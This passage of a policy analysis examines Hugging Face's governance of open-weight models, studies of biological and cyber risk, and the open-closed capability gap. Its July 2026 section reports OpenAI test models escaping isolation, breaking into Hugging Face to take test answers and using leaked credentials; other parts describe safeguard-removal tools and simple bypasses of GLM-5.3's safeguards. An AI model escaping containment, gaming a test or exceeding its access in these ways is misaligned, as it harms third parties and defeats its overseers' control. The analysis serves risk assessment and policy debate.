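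Hugging Face also told the NTIA that good platform governance can sharply reduce the availability of a harmful model. A platform can warn users, steer them to safer models, gate access or remove the model. The company claimed only that it could make copies harder to find, not that it could recall them. It said that closed developers, by contrast, may hesitate to withdraw a model that they have built into a successful product.

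Hugging Face's content policy forbids material designed to damage or break into computer systems, and material that attempts to generate malicious code, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. When users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers making it less visible, asking the uploader to make it private, gating it or disabling access.

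An early test came in June 2022, when Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, uploaded a language model called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned it on posts from an abusive politics board on the website 4chan and had let it post thousands of messages there. Hugging Face first limited and later disabled access to the model. This made the model harder to get, which is all the company had claimed such measures would do. The episode also supports the company's view that test scores are not enough for decisions about access, because Kilcher reported that the model beat GPT-3 on a standard test of truthfulness.

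In 2025 Hugging Face had to deal with thousands of models at once, rather than a single notorious one like GPT-4chan. Civitai, another site for sharing models, had banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. Its users copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Many were clearly meant for sexual images, which Hugging Face bans when the person shown has not consented. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the models were still up more than a week after 404 Media's report. Hugging Face removed some of them after journalists sent it the links, but it did not ban the most prolific uploaders.

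A year later, AI Forensics reviewed nearly 500 Spaces, the browser applications on Hugging Face's site, and found signs of output moderation in 3% of them. The researchers also set up their own image tools on the site, without advertising them for sexual use, and recorded what visitors requested. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* reports that 73% of requests were sexual. Of those, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

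These findings are especially damaging to the company's claim because it had ranked intimate imagery as the first risk, and because Spaces run online, so stopping one doesn't require recalling downloaded files. Hugging Face reportedly admitted a "gap" in safeguards among some developers, but said it could not technically filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked Delangue whether the company had tried to do so.

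Models without safeguards are harder to judge, because removing refusals doesn't break a rule in itself. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. That is about 0.2% of its 3 million models. The count misses models whose safeguards were removed but not tagged as such, and it doesn't measure how capable the tagged models are.

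Stokel-Walker found that Hugging Face had removed one model, in early October, whose uploader had explicitly marketed it for offensive cyberattacks. Other models with similar descriptions remained, and the company did not answer questions about why it had treated them differently. The same uploader still offered another unrestricted model behind a gate, but users only had to accept its conditions to get the files, which may discourage casual visitors but does not prevent criminals from downloading them.

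Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, argues that an unrestricted model is simply "an answering machine", not necessarily built for crime. It may answer a novelist's question about poisons or help a company's security staff attack their own network. He says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey who criticises Hugging Face for hosting these models, agrees that they help professionals investigate flaws.

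This is a reasonable defence of general-purpose models, and it fits a policy that forbids material "designed" for break-ins. It is much weaker for models that their uploaders advertise for attacks. Stokel-Walker describes one whose makers claim they tested it by generating working ransomware, which appears to fall under the ban on malicious code. Professional testers might also want such a model, but Hugging Face could ask them to prove who they are.

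Hosting models whose safeguards have been removed also adds marginal risk. Skilled criminals can remove the safeguards themselves, so a ready-made copy saves them only some work. Woodward worries that Hugging Face offers these copies to everyone, including people who could not have made them. Kapoor and colleagues made a similar point about intimate imagery. They thought it generally infeasible to stop the spread of the underlying image models, but called crackdowns on distributing versions tailored for abuse "feasible and warranted".

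## What the evidence shows on biology, cyberattacks and loss of control

Critics of open release worry most about biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but researchers have studied the three very unevenly. In biology, they have run one large trial with people in a laboratory. They have tested models' hacking skills many times. The most telling evidence on loss of control is a July 2026 incident in which Hugging Face was the victim. Few of these studies measure how much risk releasing weights adds.

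### Biology

Most tests of biological risk ask a model exam-style questions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, instead tested people doing laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked without guidance on five tasks that together simulate how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

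Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so AI made no measurable difference to the main result. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69%, compared with 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

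The result is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A huge effect is therefore unlikely for these users and models, but a modest one is quite possible.

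The trial compared people who used AI with people who did not. It used only closed models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so it did not measure the effect of publishing weights. The results are still relevant to open models because participants used versions without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They therefore got help close to what an equally capable open model would have given.

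Open models have since passed that level of general ability. The newest model in the trial dated from August 2025. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates its overall capabilities as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That rating is weak evidence about biology in particular, but it means the trial's results may not apply to the models people can download today. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case. They also left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they did not test trained biologists, who are better able to spot a model's mistakes.

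OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), directly examined the risks of open release by simulating a well-funded attacker who has the weights. The researchers let the model browse the web and trained it by trial and error on tasks related to creating biological threats. The retrained model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. Testing a model after deliberate tampering is the right design for assessing open release, since an attacker can do the same. But the study relied on test scores, and the laboratory trial suggests that such scores exaggerate what novices can do.

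In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested safety by design, an approach Hugging Face had recommended to the NTIA. They removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and trained models from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of text related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered data resisted this more than ten times as well as models that relied on protections added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

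However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. They were also small, with 6.9 billion weights each, whereas leading open models are many times larger and often run with search tools. Filtering is still the most promising safeguard for open weights in biology, because it leaves less knowledge for an attacker to unlock. But a developer has to choose it before training starts and cannot apply it to a model that people have already downloaded.

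### How far open models trail closed ones

Hacking is easier to test than biology, since a model can attempt a whole attack on a simulated network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran this test on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open-weight models. It also gave them 70 shorter tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 are very similar.

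| Open model | Test | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

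One of the simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. An attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so real networks would be harder to break into, but AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The models' safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again.

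The lag gives defenders time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build sophisticated attacks on its own, and offered it only to trusted defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). This is the best practical evidence for holding back a model that is clearly ahead. The value of holding it back depends on how many of those flaws people repaired before an open model caught up, which took less than five months.

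### The model and the system around it

Two weeks after the Mythos announcement, Hugging Face published *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), which attributes Mythos's success to a whole system rather than to the model alone. That system combines a lot of computing power, training data rich in software, a program that directs the model's search for flaws, speed, and some freedom to act alone. According to the post, smaller models in systems built by security experts could get similar results for less money. If so, withholding a single model's weights offers less protection than it seems to.

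But attackers can build systems too. A criminal group probably could not train a capable model itself, but it can rent computers and write a program to direct one whose weights are published. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes how criminals could run models of this level on their own machines to manage teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in. Hugging Face's claim also strengthens the critics' point that tests before release can miss what users later get a model to do.

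The company also claims that openness helps defenders. It divides repairing a flaw into detection, verification, coordination and distribution of the fix. Many people can share this work in an open project, while the maker of a closed program has to do it all. Secrecy also protects closed programs less than it used to, because AI can increasingly work out how a program functions without its source code. These are good arguments for open software, but not necessarily for open-weight models, because programmers can repair open software with the help of a closed model.

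Hugging Face makes a narrower case for open weights in the post, arguing that they give smaller organisations the same kind of tools that attackers have. It also mentions privacy and fine-tuning, which matter especially to organisations that handle sensitive data.

### GLM-5.3

In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. It delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, but gave selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai argued small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. Z.ai also said it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave those systems out.

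Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested the safeguards in September. Simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was testing its own models, so an outside test of both companies' models would be more convincing. If the result holds, the hosted model's safeguards resist basic evasion, which is one of the conditions under which Hugging Face, in 2024, considered open weights riskier than hosted access. The percentages matter most for attackers who cannot remove a model's refusals themselves.

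The model's abilities were considerable but uneven. GLM-5.3 had a 12% success rate at exploiting known browser flaws, and an attacker can try again with little effort. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance, at least one of ten would succeed about 72% of the time (1 − 0.88¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, however, and a model may exploit a few flaws repeatedly but never manage the rest. Browser makers have usually fixed known flaws, so these attacks mainly threaten people who have not updated their browsers.

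The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage cyberattacks. The model completed 3 of them at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models.

Tests like these measure what a model can do, not how much harm people have done with it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and that, more than a month after its release, there was little public evidence that much had changed.

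A wave of critical vulnerabilities and reported hacks followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert also described an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to create a website that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it. A criminal would still have to lure people to the site.

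The October surge in vulnerability disclosures is hard to interpret. It may mean that defence is working, since defenders disclose vulnerabilities so that people can fix them. The number of disclosures also doesn't show whether people found the flaws with an open model, a closed one or none.

The low rating that Kapoor and colleagues gave the risk from software flaws in early 2024 needs revising. Defenders with access to the best closed models still have better tools, as Kapoor and colleagues assumed, but their lead has shrunk to a few months, and many small organisations never had that access. It is also no longer safe to assume that better models make little difference, because researchers have built a working browser attack with an open model.

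### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it had reduced their refusals and left out the safety classifiers. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its systems and took them. According to OpenAI (2026), all the evidence suggests that they were intent only on solving the test. They also entered four accounts on other services using login details they had found exposed online.

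This was a limited loss of control. The models acted against their operators' intentions and reached another company's systems before anyone stopped them. OpenAI's security staff noticed the unusual activity, and Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion.

Hugging Face did not yet know whose models had attacked it. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and find out what the models had done. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading hosted models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. None of the attack data or the credentials in it left the company.

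Clément Delangue took the incident as proof that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. He called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". A closed developer had failed to contain its own models, and an open model had helped the victim when the closed ones refused.

The incident can also be read the opposite way, as showing how dangerous capable agents already are without their usual safeguards. OpenAI had weakened those safeguards for a test, but anyone who downloads an open model can weaken its safeguards permanently. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the prototype afterwards and restricted researchers' access, which no developer could have done with published weights.

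Both readings are partly right, but neither settles whether developers should publish their strongest models. The isolation failed, and the same could happen to a developer that tests a model before publishing it. Closed developers can address the blocked requests by offering vetted defenders models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to such a programme. However, a victim without prior approval would lose time, and its data would still go to an outside company.

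GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models, yet it was good enough to analyse an attack by two of OpenAI's most capable models. The incident is therefore strong evidence that defenders benefit from a capable open model, but much weaker evidence that they need open weights at the frontier. Hugging Face drew a more modest lesson than its chief executive. It advised organisations to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack, and added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

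### Autonomy and openness

More than a year before the intrusion, some Hugging Face researchers had warned about agents, AI systems that can take actions as well as answer questions. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risk to people grows as they hand over more control. They ranked systems by autonomy, from a model that only processes text to an agent that writes and runs its own code without human limits, and opposed building the last kind. They attributed the danger to autonomy, whether or not the weights are public.

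In an April 2026 post on cybersecurity, Hugging Face noted that Mythos could apparently operate with close to full autonomy, which the company had advised against because of the potential loss of control. It recommended agents that can take only certain kinds of action and need a person's approval for some steps. It added that this approval means little unless the person can see what the agent did and why, which is easier when the agent's software and records are open to inspection.

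The July intrusion fits this account well, since both models were closed and had room to pursue a goal by means nobody had foreseen. But openness affects who can limit a model's autonomy. Once the weights are public, whoever runs a copy decides how much autonomy it gets, and Hugging Face can only advise them.

Limits also have to work when a model does not follow instructions. AsiaOne reported that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests by Irregular. But open weights make such faults easier for outsiders to investigate. Anyone with enough computing power can study GLM-5.3, whereas METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups assessing how OpenAI's models behaved in July, depend on OpenAI for access to the prototype.
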